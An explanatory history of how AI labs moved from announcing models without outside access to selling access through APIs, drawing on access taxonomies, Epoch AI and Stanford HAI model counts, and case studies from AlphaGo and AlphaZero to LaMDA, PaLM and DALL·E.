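# How AI labs moved from announcing results without access to selling access through APIs

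## What it means to release an AI model

An AI model is a trained system made up of a large set of numbers, which computers use to produce text, images or decisions. The company or university that trains a model decides how much of it outsiders may see, use or keep, and releasing the model means giving them some of that access. A lab can also announce a result without giving access, so that people can read about the system but cannot use or download it.

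For years the leading AI labs announced many of their best results without giving outsiders access to the models. In June 2020 OpenAI began letting outside programmers send text over the internet to GPT-3, its newest language model, and soon charged them by the amount of text. By 2025 this kind of access had become the most common way to release a notable model. The change affects who can check a lab's results, who can build a business on them, and how easily rivals can catch up.

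### What a lab can share

A paper describes how a lab built a model and gives its scores on standard tests. A skilled reader can try to rebuild the system from that description, but often fails. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) reports that the researcher Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers without consulting the original code and succeeded with 63.5% of them. Papers and blog posts also include samples of a model's output. A sample proves that the model produced something good at least once, but the lab chooses which samples to publish. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) mentions showcases of generated images that contained only animals or human silhouettes, so viewers could learn little about bias from them.

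Training code makes a model from data, and inference code runs the finished model. An outsider with the training code and the data can repeat the experiment. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier study in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, but five of fifteen that shared only data. The gap is wide, though 22 papers are too few for a precise rate. Repeating an experiment also requires paying for computing. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, cites an estimate of about $5 million for training GPT-3.

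A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model without paying to train it again. If anyone may download them, with or without limits on use, the model is called open-weight. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the consequences of releasing weights. A hospital, for example, can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. But the developer cannot see what users do with the model, and cannot take it back because people keep the copies they saved. A researcher who wants to trace a model's bias to its source also needs the training data, which developers of open-weight models often don't release.

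A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight NVIDIA H100 processors at about $25,000 each, not including the cost of servers.

A lab can instead let people use a model without giving them any files. With hosted access, they use it through a website or app that the developer runs. They can type requests and judge the answers, which is enough to catch some false claims, but they cannot easily connect the model to their own software. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Outsiders can use it to put thousands of test questions to the model or to build a product around it.

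API customers still cannot look inside the model, and they lose access when the developer retires it. Kapoor and colleagues say that retiring models undermines attempts to repeat published research. Copying a model is harder through an API than with its weights, but customers can partly copy it by training another model on its outputs. OpenAI limited the detail in GPT-3's replies and capped each customer's use. A staff member told Shevlane that copying was a realistic worry only with the company's very largest customers.

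### Solaiman's six levels of access

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, arranged these options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. She based it on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | Gopher, a language model from DeepMind |
| Gradual or staged | Larger versions, or wider access, in steps | GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI |
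| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or app | Midjourney, an image generator |
| Cloud-based or API | Use through the customer's own software | GPT-3, from OpenAI |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B, a language model from Meta |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research project |

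Solaiman places each system by its original release, so GPT-2 is at the staged level even though anyone can now download it. Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it describes moving through several levels over time. The scale also doesn't specify who gets access. A developer can restrict an API to approved applicants or make it generally available, so that any customer in a supported country can sign up. A developer can also try to restrict a download to approved users, but the restriction fails as soon as one of them shares the file.

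Kapoor and colleagues use a simpler division, calling a model open if its weights are widely available and closed otherwise. They divide models this way because developers cannot undo the release of weights. This may be the most important distinction for questions of misuse, but it is too coarse for a history of access because it puts Gopher, which outsiders could not use at all, in the same class as GPT-3, which they could pay to use.

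### From a prompt to the bill

Coakley and colleagues, for example, used a language model through an API to read 56,800 conference papers and find out how many shared code, data and other details.

For each paper, the team's script combines the text with a list of questions into a prompt and sends it to the provider's servers. Software there splits the prompt into tokens, the chunks of text by which providers measure and bill API use. A short word is usually one token and a longer word several. The model then assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The server picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete or reaches a length limit. A setting called temperature lets the customer adjust how often the server picks an unlikely token. The server returns the answer to the script, which saves it, while the model's weights stay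 on the provider's machines throughout.

Because every request passes through those machines, the provider can also set rules, watch for breaches and close accounts. Writers on AI governance call this structured access. OpenAI staff told Shevlane that they were building automatic classifiers to screen GPT-3's output. The model produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day in March 2021, too many for any human team to read.

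Most providers price input and output separately, per million tokens:

cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Coakley and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they list at $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Their estimates work out to about 13,000 tokens a paper, so reading one cost roughly 0.4 cents, and a 1,000-token answer would add a quarter of a cent. Input for the full set cost about $222. Sending the same text to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at $15 per million tokens, would have cost $11,076. Under this pay-as-you-go pricing, customers pay for the text processed and sign no long contract. The team also considered three open-weight models, which had no fee per token, but dropped them because running them on its own hardware would have taken too long.

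### Two customs before 2020

Academic AI researchers were expected to share what they built. In Shevlane's account, they submitted a short paper to a conference such as NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest in machine learning, and put their code on GitHub, a website for sharing software. Reviewers viewed a link to the code favorably. If retraining the model would have cost too much, colleagues expected the researchers to upload the weights as well. The reasons were scientific, since code served as the lab notebook and the model itself was the most exact description of what the researchers had built.

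The custom of releasing code with papers was fairly recent. Coakley and colleagues found open code in 13% of empirical papers from 2014 at five leading conferences, rising to 69% in 2024. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of papers with code at least doubled between 2016 and 2021 at major machine learning, robotics and control conferences. The share was already high shortly before the GPT-3 API launched. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) cites 74.4% for the final versions of NeurIPS 2019 papers and 64% for ICML 2019.

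Those figures count links, and a link may lead to an empty page. Hicsonmez and colleagues used software to follow the links and check what was there. By their count, about half the papers at NeurIPS 2024 had publicly available training or testing code, and only about a fifth had publicly available trained weights. Some of the rest were theoretical papers with no model to share. Still, the claim that researchers shared their models is much stronger than the claim that they shared their code, and the evidence for it is weaker.

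Company labs often published many papers at the same conferences. Google had 178 at NeurIPS in 2020, more than any university group. Reviewers judged the paper, and NeurIPS encouraged releasing code but did not require it, so a company could get scientific credit without releasing its system. It could also release only parts of its work. Google researchers published work that relied on JFT-300M, an internal collection of labelled images, but did not release the collection. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a common compromise in which a company releases weights and inference code, perhaps under a binding licence, but withholds the training code.

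Two studies found that company papers came with code less often than academic ones. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) examined 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, of which 69 came with code. The odds of released code for a paper written entirely by company researchers were about 22% of those for a wholly academic one. Comparing odds can make the difference sound larger than it is in percentages. If 80% of academic papers had code, for example, about 47% of company papers would. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) found a smaller percentage gap than in this example when it surveyed papers from EMNLP 2022, a language-processing conference. Public code was available for 94% of academic papers and 75% of industry papers.

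Coakley and colleagues seem at first to contradict both, because they found no systematic difference between academic papers and papers with at least one company author across seven kinds of documentation. But the seven include details such as the hardware used and how the data was divided. On open code alone, academic papers shared more often in most of the yearly comparisons. The company share of papers had also fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, and the researchers suggest that firms may now submit mainly the work they are content to share. None of these counts include work that companies never submit.

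Many company papers came with code and many academic papers did not, so a reader in 2019 could not tell from the author's employer alone whether a system would be available.

### What companies already sold

Companies had also sold AI through APIs before 2020. Software companies have long used APIs to let others build on a product without seeing how it works. Uber, for example, can build Google's navigation into its own app. By 2016 cloud companies were selling machine learning this way. A customer of Amazon's Rekognition could send in a photograph and get back labels, such as "dog" or "car", with a confidence score for each. In the same year Florian Tramèr and colleagues published methods for stealing a model through a prediction API. Fortune (2020), reporting on OpenAI's launch, compared the product to language-processing services that Amazon and Google already sold.

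In those services, the provider fixed the task. A customer who wanted something other than image labels, for example, had to find another service or train a model. OpenAI (2020) instead offered a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface. Customers described the task in the prompt, perhaps with an example or two, so the same model could translate a sentence or correct its grammar. The model was also a research result at the frontier, meaning it was among the most capable of its kind. OpenAI had published the GPT-3 paper only weeks earlier, and under the academic custom its readers would have hoped to download the model. Instead, they had to apply for access. VentureBeat reported that a test version would be free for two months to customers OpenAI approved.

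### Chronology

- **March 2016:** DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol; the public cannot use the system.
- **November 2016:** Amazon launches Rekognition, an image-labelling API.
- **February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases only a small version.
- **June 2020:** OpenAI opens its API to approved customers, with GPT-3 as the first model.
- **September 2020:** OpenAI licenses GPT-3 to Microsoft and continues to offer the API.
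- **November 2021:** OpenAI ends the waiting list for its API in supported countries.
- **August 2022:** Stability AI releases the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT as a free website.
- **March 2023:** The weights of Meta's LLaMA, meant for approved researchers, spread online.
- **December 2024:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases the weights of DeepSeek-V3.
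- **September 2026:** Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit logs of their main experiments with each paper, for reviewers to check.

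## Counts of models by type of access, 2014 to 2025

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI statistics, has the broadest count of how developers release their models. It covers "notable" models, which staff at the research group Epoch AI select from a much larger database. In 2025, developers released 45 of the 95 notable models through an API, the most common type of release. Open weights with no restrictions on use came second.

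Stanford HAI reports that API-only releases have risen steadily since 2020, the year OpenAI launched its API. The number of notable models on the list also grew, from 50 in 2020 to 119 in 2023, so API-only releases would probably have increased even if developers' habits had stayed the same. The total then fell to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. If API-only releases kept rising in those years, their share of the total must have risen too.

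Over the same years, developers became less willing to publish their training code. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had unreleased code. By 2023, the code for most notable models was unreleased, and in 2025 developers withheld it for 80 of the 95 models and made it open source for four. Fewer outsiders could therefore rebuild a notable model, even though more could use one. Open code was more common in conference research, where Coakley and colleagues found that 69% of empirical papers at leading conferences had it in 2024. This is mostly because conference papers come from thousands of research groups, many of them at universities, while companies produce nearly all the notable models.

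### How Epoch labels a model

Epoch AI labels a model "API access" if people can use it only through an API, or through an API and a hosted service. If the public can also download the weights, Epoch AI counts the model as open-weight instead. The figure of 45 therefore undercounts the notable models sold through an API, because it leaves out the open-weight ones.

Some models with downloadable weights were also offered through hosted services. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) named a main distribution channel for the flagship model of each of ten developers. The channel was Stability AI's own API for Stable Diffusion 2 and Microsoft's Azure cloud service for Meta's Llama 2. Because both models had downloadable weights, neither would add to the API count under Epoch's definitions.

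Epoch AI's label "Hosted access (no API)" covers chatbot websites and similar services. A Stanford HAI footnote defines the term as renting computing power from a cloud company, but Epoch's definition applies here because the labels are Epoch's. "Unreleased" means that the public has no access. Some models are labeled "unknown", and many have no label. Epoch had filled in the access field for 2,881 of the 3,731 models in its full database (77%), and the training code field for 65%. About 1,100 of the 3,731 models are notable.

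### Industry's share of the list

Companies working alone built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%. Five were collaborations between companies and universities, and one came from academia. OpenAI contributed 19 models, Google 12 and China's Alibaba 11, so a policy change at any of the three would visibly change the yearly count.

Industry's share of the listed models has grown steadily over the past decade, according to Stanford HAI. If companies had always preferred to sell access and universities had always preferred to upload weights, this growth would have made API releases more common even if no lab had changed its policy. The rise since 2020 probably combines this effect with real changes of policy. Separating the two would require comparing the same labs over time, which a count of models per year does not do.

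In *70 Years of AI*, Malik analyzed 3,305 models from Epoch's full database and found that coming from a company was the strongest predictor that a model's weights would be closed, ahead of its size, training compute and field. Academic developers were much more likely to release weights. In this larger group, where most models are not notable, 43% of those from 2024 and 51% of those from 2025 had open weights. These percentages are rough because they depend on how an analyst treats the many models without an access label. Even so, selling access through an API appears more typical of the best-known models than of AI models in general.

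### More closed systems after the first API

Solaiman placed prominent generative systems from 2018 to 2022 on timelines according to how developers first released them. Most of the early systems were open. Restrictions became more common after OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, and the number of closed systems rose sharply after 2021. Solaiman does not classify GPT-3 as closed.

Closed systems became more common after the GPT-3 API launched in June 2020, which counts against the claim that the API ended the practice of announcing models without access. The timelines also begin with a period of openness, which counts against the idea that labs had always withheld their models.

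One explanation is that developers were building more systems of every kind. Epoch's list of notable models grew from 50 in 2020 to 91 in 2022, and Solaiman describes a rise in the number of closed systems but doesn't give their share of the total. API releases and closed systems could therefore have increased together. Even so, the number of closed systems was still growing two years after the API's launch, so developers had clearly not stopped keeping systems closed.

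In Solaiman's timelines, Google and DeepMind, both owned by Alphabet, account for more of the closed systems than any other developers. OpenAI was the company that most often gave partial access to its systems. The most open systems came mainly from smaller groups founded to be open, such as EleutherAI, a decentralized research collective. So OpenAI could have changed its practice in 2020 while the Alphabet labs continued to publish results without giving outsiders access to their systems.

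By October 2023, outsiders could use the main model of each of the ten developers that Bommasani and colleagues scored. Three developers released their models' weights. Six others, including Google, offered their main model through an API or a cloud platform for developers, and Inflection offered its model through a chatbot called Pi. The sample is small, and the researchers chose prominent companies, but it puts Google's change no later than 2023, about three years after the GPT-3 API. The counts don't explain the delay.

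Solaiman's timelines draw on existing efforts to track models and are not exhaustive. They include only base systems, not versions that developers later updated or trained further. The timeline that combines text, image, audio and video systems gives each system equal weight, so a minor music generator counts as much as a leading language model. Because the timelines stop in 2022, they cannot show when the number of closed systems began to fall.

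### When a label depends on the date

How OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 is classified depends on the date used. OpenAI first offered it only through a hosted service, then added an API seven months later. Solaiman goes by the original release and counts DALL·E 2 as hosted, but it would count as an API model if classified by the access available a year later. Stable Diffusion changed category even faster. Stability AI planned to offer hosted access first and the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

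Counts of unreleased models taken from Epoch AI's database are likely to be too low for the years when labs announced models first and gave access later. Epoch records one date for each model, which may be the date of its publication, announcement or release, and has no separate field for when access began. The entry for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, for example, combines the December 2023 date of its announcement with the label "API access". If a lab announced a model in 2021 and first sold access in 2023, the database could show it as an API model from 2021, and a count of unreleased models would miss it for the two years when nobody outside the lab could use it.

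The totals also change as Epoch AI adds old and new models. Stanford HAI used a snapshot from February 12, 2026, and warns that its yearly totals may not match those in its previous report. Epoch was still updating the files in November 2026, so a count made from them now may differ again.

### What makes a model notable

Epoch AI currently counts a model as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, historical significance, or state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognized benchmark. A model also qualifies if its training cost was above $1 million in 2023 prices and at least 1% of that of the most expensive model so far. Staff may add other models that they judge equally notable.

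These tests affect how many models of each access type are counted. The usage test requires a million users, so it only adds models that people can use. As chatbots and similar products became popular, more models could qualify this way. A withheld model has to qualify through its results, its cost or its historical importance, and the first two depend on what the lab discloses. Citations take years to build up, so recent models depend more on the other tests than older ones do.

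The rules for inclusion have also changed. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still gave the citation threshold as 1,000. A stricter threshold excludes some academic papers that would have qualified before, and academic papers are more likely to come with weights. It is unclear how many models this affected. The list is best treated as a record of models that informed people considered important, and small differences between years don't mean much.

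### The largest models

Counting only the largest models avoids part of this problem, because size is easier to define than importance. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations the computers carry out. Epoch calls a model large-scale if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, roughly the amount used for GPT-3.

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 81 large-scale models. The first two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo from 2017. The next came in 2020, when Google announced its Meena chatbot and OpenAI announced GPT-3. No model of this size had downloadable weights until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, about five years after the first ones appeared.

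After that, open weights spread quickly. By April 2024 the public could download 38 of the 81 known models for free, up from none about two years earlier. Twelve of them came from organizations in China. Cottier, You and Martemianova (2024), in *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights*, counted 84 downloadable models that June. At this scale, APIs were therefore only one of the ways labs began to give access.

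Rahman and colleagues found that 86% of the downloadable models had used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, near the bottom of the range. The largest, Falcon-180B from the Technology Innovation Institute, used about a fifth as much computing as GPT-4. But computing is only a rough guide to ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

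At the very top, API access was the most common type. An Epoch spreadsheet from early 2025, *Compute-intensive models*, ranks models by estimated training compute and gives each an access label. The 16 largest all date from March 2023 or later:

| Year | API access | Open weights | Hosted, no API | Unreleased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025, to February | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
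| Total | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The three open-weight models are Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, though the licence for Mistral's model allows only research and noncommercial use. The two hosted models are Grok-2 and Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI. Selling access had become normal among competing companies in both the United States and China, with API models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Zhipu AI and ByteDance, among others.

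The ranking is uncertain. The spreadsheet marks only four of the 16 compute figures as "confident", which Epoch AI defines as accurate within a factor of three. It marks seven as "speculative", meaning they could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction. Apart from Grok-3, the largest of the 16 models used only about four times as much compute as the smallest, so better estimates could reorder the list or bring in other models. But they would be less likely to change which type of access is most common, since 11 of the 16 models are labeled as having API access.

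Counts for earlier years are less reliable because there were so few large models. One decision about what to include can change the percentages a great deal. For 2020, Rahman and colleagues give 11 models above 10^23 FLOP in their summary but two in the body of their report. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) gives five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024. These figures can support the claim that the largest models became available for download late, but not the precise share that was unreleased each year.

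The zero in the table's last column should also be read with care, because of how researchers find large models. To list those above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI checked recent releases from leading labs, benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. A model usually appears in those places because people can use it or because its developer has announced it. When a developer gives too few details, Epoch estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores, which someone must have published. All 33 models the search found had been publicly disclosed. One of them, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch listed it, so an announced model can appear on the list before anyone outside its developer can use it.

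These counts omit any model that a lab trains and never mentions. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that labs may keep large models secret and say that they don't know how many they missed. The fall in announcements without access is therefore better established than any fall in the number of models withheld, because a lab that stops announcing its unreleased models looks the same in the data as a lab that has none.

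## Results announced without access: the record from 2016 to 2022

The labs' own papers and posts help show how long people could read about a system before they could use it. Epoch AI's data can hide this delay because it gives only one date for each model. The table covers eleven prominent systems that DeepMind, Google and OpenAI announced between 2016 and 2022. The labs withheld access to all eleven, so the table cannot show how common the practice was.

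| System | What outsiders could see or try | Reason given at the time | First public use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (DeepMind, January 2016) | Paper, broadcast matches, game records | No clear reason | Never |
| AlphaZero (DeepMind, December 2017) | Papers, pseudocode, a selection of games | No clear reason | Never; volunteers rebuilt it |
| OpenAI Five (OpenAI, June 2018) | Broadcast matches, four days of public games | No clear reason | April 2019, as an opponent only |
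| AlphaStar (DeepMind, January 2019) | Broadcast matches, replays, anonymous online games | No clear reason | July 2019, as an opponent only |
| Meena (Google, January 2020) | Paper, sample conversations | Safety and bias | Never; its successor was LaMDA |
| DALL·E (OpenAI, January 2021) | Paper, gallery of images, code for one component | No clear reason, but a plan to study social effects | Successor DALL·E 2: limited in April 2022, open in September 2022 |
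| LaMDA (Google, May 2021) | Stage demo, later a paper | Bias, hateful or misleading text, misuse | August 2022, in a small US test |
| Gopher (DeepMind, December 2021) | Paper, test scores, sample dialogues | Safety work needed before use in products | Never |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, March 2022) | Paper, test scores | Safety work needed before use in products | Never |
| PaLM (Google, April 2022) | Paper, test scores, sample answers | Safety work needed before use in products | March 2023, for selected developers |
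| Imagen (Google, May 2022) | Paper, selected images, test prompts | Misuse and biased training data | November 2022, in a limited demo |

### Matches in place of access

DeepMind trained AlphaGo on 30 million positions from expert games and then had it improve by playing itself, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. A public match is better evidence than a set of samples because the lab cannot leave out the games it loses. But the match had only five games, and spectators could not test AlphaGo on positions of their own. In May 2017, after AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie, DeepMind retired it from competition and published 50 games it had played against itself.

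OpenAI gave the public more contact with OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. After it beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against it online for four days, then shut the service down. OpenAI Five lost only 42 of 7,257 games, though under rules that allowed just 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Thousands of players could look for weaknesses, and a few teams found some.

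DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, won ten games against two professionals before its public debut in January 2019. Players without access to the program found a flaw in the test when they studied the replays DeepMind published and noticed that AlphaStar sometimes clicked faster and more precisely than a person could. DeepMind tightened the limits on its speed and that summer entered it anonymously on the game's European online ladder, against players who had agreed that they might face it. This later version ranked above 99.8% of active players.

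### AlphaZero and its disputed match

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with no human games to study, only the rules. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. A search procedure uses both to look ahead and arrives at a better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays itself with these until the game ends in a result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

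loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third penalizes large weights. The constant c sets how much the third penalty counts. The improved network plays the next round of games, and the cycle repeats.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. Chess players were impressed, but some doubted that the match was fair. Doggers collected their reactions in *AlphaZero Chess* for Chess.com. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected that DeepMind had used a year-old version with too little memory and had fixed the thinking time at one minute a move, which kept Stockfish from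 managing its own time. He expected many more draws under normal conditions.

A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues described a better test in the Science paper *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, with three hours for each player plus 15 seconds a move, and won 155 and lost six. Its share of wins fell from 28% to 15.5% and the share of draws rose from 72% to about 84%, so Romstad was right about the draws, but AlphaZero was still clearly ahead. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a library of opening moves. chess24 judged the new matches much more rigorous, though DeepMind still ran all of them itself.

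DeepMind published its Science paper, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), with pseudocode, an outline of a program that people can read but computers cannot run. It also offered 210 chess games and 100 shogi games for download. Anyone could use Stockfish, a free chess program, to look for AlphaZero's mistakes in the chess games, but 210 games were too few to check the score of a 1,000-game match. The chess writers Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan analyzed thousands of AlphaZero's games for a book.

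The 2018 post gives no reason for keeping the program private. Some enthusiasts could have afforded to run it, since AlphaZero played on one machine with four of Google's TPU chips, and DeepMind compared each chip's speed to that of a high-end graphics card already on sale. There were possible buyers too. When Doggers asked leading players what they would pay to be the only one with access, Sergey Karjakin offered perhaps $100,000 and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave said it would be worth "easily seven figures." Others would have paid little, and Hikaru Nakamura refused to bid, saying that "anything that is not available to the general public just isn't legit."

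### How outsiders rebuilt AlphaZero

Romstad had suggested that volunteers might pool their computers to build a similar program, and a project to do this for Go, Leela Zero, had already begun. It was an open rebuild of AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned only from its own games. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) dates Leela Zero's first release to October 25, 2017, within a week of DeepMind's paper. Volunteers ran a program that played games and sent them to a central server, which trained new networks on them. The project kept a new network only if it beat the current best.

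A sister project, Leela Chess Zero, applied the method to chess. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) describes its progress from weak play to a first win over a human grandmaster in April 2018. In February 2019 it won a cup competition against top chess programs. The project published its code and weights, and *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) notes that people believe some of its later models are stronger than AlphaZero.

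Facebook rebuilt DeepMind's Go program with its own researchers and computers. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) complained that the "unavailability of code and models" made DeepMind's approach very hard to reproduce or improve. They listed the settings they had to choose themselves because DeepMind's papers had omitted them or left them unclear. These included a constant that controls how widely the search explores and the number of past games kept for training. An early version won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. Facebook released the code, the trained models and 20 million games of self-play.

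The computing needed to train a strong Go program then fell quickly. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) estimated that AlphaZero's main Go run had used the equivalent of about 41 years on a single TPU. Facebook's run used about 74 years on a single graphics processor (GPU). By 2020, Wu's own program, KataGo, had surpassed Facebook's after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, equivalent to 1.4 years on a single GPU. The comparison with DeepMind's run is rough because the chips differ.

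These projects confirmed that DeepMind's method worked, and Tanksley and Wunsch argue that success without DeepMind's code was stronger confirmation than rerunning that code would have been. The rebuilds could not confirm the score of the 1,000-game match or the strength of the original AlphaZero, because nobody outside DeepMind could play against it. The method also suits games unusually well, because the rules determine the winner and the program produces its own training data. Tanksley and Wunsch say that attempts to rebuild the original AlphaGo had stalled partly because AlphaGo needed so many records of human games.

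### Meena and LaMDA

Google's chatbots were harder to check because a conversation has no rules for deciding a winner. To test Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, or weights, Google hired crowdworkers to chat with several bots and mark whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The score was the average of the two percentages. Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that they were "not currently releasing an external research demo" because of challenges with safety and bias. They added that Google might release the weights in the coming months, but it never did.

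Google published some of its chatbot Meena's conversations. Three months later, Facebook released BlenderBot, a chatbot with downloadable weights, and asked people to compare its conversations with Meena's. Three quarters said they would rather have a long conversation with BlenderBot. The comparison was a fair use of the published conversations, but Facebook's researchers could not put new questions to Meena or see how it handled an abusive user.

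Google announced LaMDA, a conversational language model, at its developer conference in May 2021. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can have eerily human-like conversations* (2021), chief executive Sundar Pichai showed it speaking as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. Google's announcement, *LaMDA*, mentioned plans to add conversation to more Google products but offered no access and gave no date for it. It also warned that language models can absorb biases, imitate hateful speech and repeat misleading information, and that people can misuse even a carefully trained model.

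Eight months later, the research paper *LaMDA* (2022) gave much more detail. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, and Google trained it to look up its own claims before answering. In one example, a user asks about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the first draft of the reply includes the claim that she inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is very unlikely, since Miró's career was nearly over before Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions. LaMDA searches twice, finds no support, and replaces the claim with a true one about her flower arranging.

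The Google team also reported failures. Known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the outside world. In a test where LaMDA played Mount Everest and taught facts about the mountain, about 30% of its replies contained facts that crowdworkers could not trace to a source. Google described the sample conversations as "real, albeit cherry-picked." Readers therefore learned quite a lot about LaMDA's weaknesses, but only from tests that Google had designed and run.

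In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that LaMDA was sentient and published an edited conversation with it. Google disputed the claim. Outsiders debating the transcript could not talk to LaMDA themselves to test whether it would just as readily produce text denying it was sentient.

The public got limited access to LaMDA in August 2022 through an app called AI Test Kitchen. People could ask to join, and SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reported that Google was admitting small groups in the United States first. Users chose from three activities, such as breaking a goal into a list of tasks or chatting about dogs. 9to5Google reported that they could mark LaMDA's replies as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, and that Google's own testers had recently found additional harmful replies.

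OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. At a staff meeting soon afterwards, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google faced more "reputational risk" from wrong answers than a startup did, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" (CNBC, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*).

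The May 2021 announcement had stressed harm to the public, while Dean stressed harm to Google. A chatbot that misleads millions of people can do both, since it hurts them and embarrasses its maker. But the reputational reason better explains why a large company would hold back a system that a small company would release despite similar safety problems. Dean was also defending a decision that employees had just questioned, which may have affected the reasons he gave.

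### Language models known only from papers

DeepMind and Google gave outsiders even less access to Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. DeepMind tested Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 152 tasks. Many were public benchmarks, so other labs could test their own models on them and compare results. But they could not run Gopher themselves or check whether its training data contained the answers.

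Chinchilla was easier to check because its main claim was about how to train models, and any lab with enough computers could try the same method. DeepMind used about as much computing as for Gopher but made the model a quarter of the size and trained it on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI recovered the data points from a graph in the paper. They found that one of DeepMind's three estimates of the best balance between model size and amount of training text did not fit the data well, while a corrected version agreed with the other two.

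Google published sample answers in which PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model, explained jokes and worked through arithmetic problems. The papers on all three models described the models as mainly for research and warned against using them in applications without first addressing safety and bias. That warning is sensible for products, but it doesn't explain why outside researchers could not study the models.

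### DALL·E and Imagen

OpenAI announced DALL·E, which produced images from written descriptions, in January 2021. Visitors to the web page could use a menu to change some words in a caption and see images that OpenAI had already generated. For each caption, the page showed the best 32 of 512 images, as ranked by another model, CLIP. OpenAI disclosed this selection, so a careful reader could tell that a typical image would be worse. OpenAI released the code and weights for the part of DALL·E that compresses images, but not for the part that creates them from text. It wrote that it planned to study bias in the images and effects on jobs, but did not say that these concerns were why it withheld the model.

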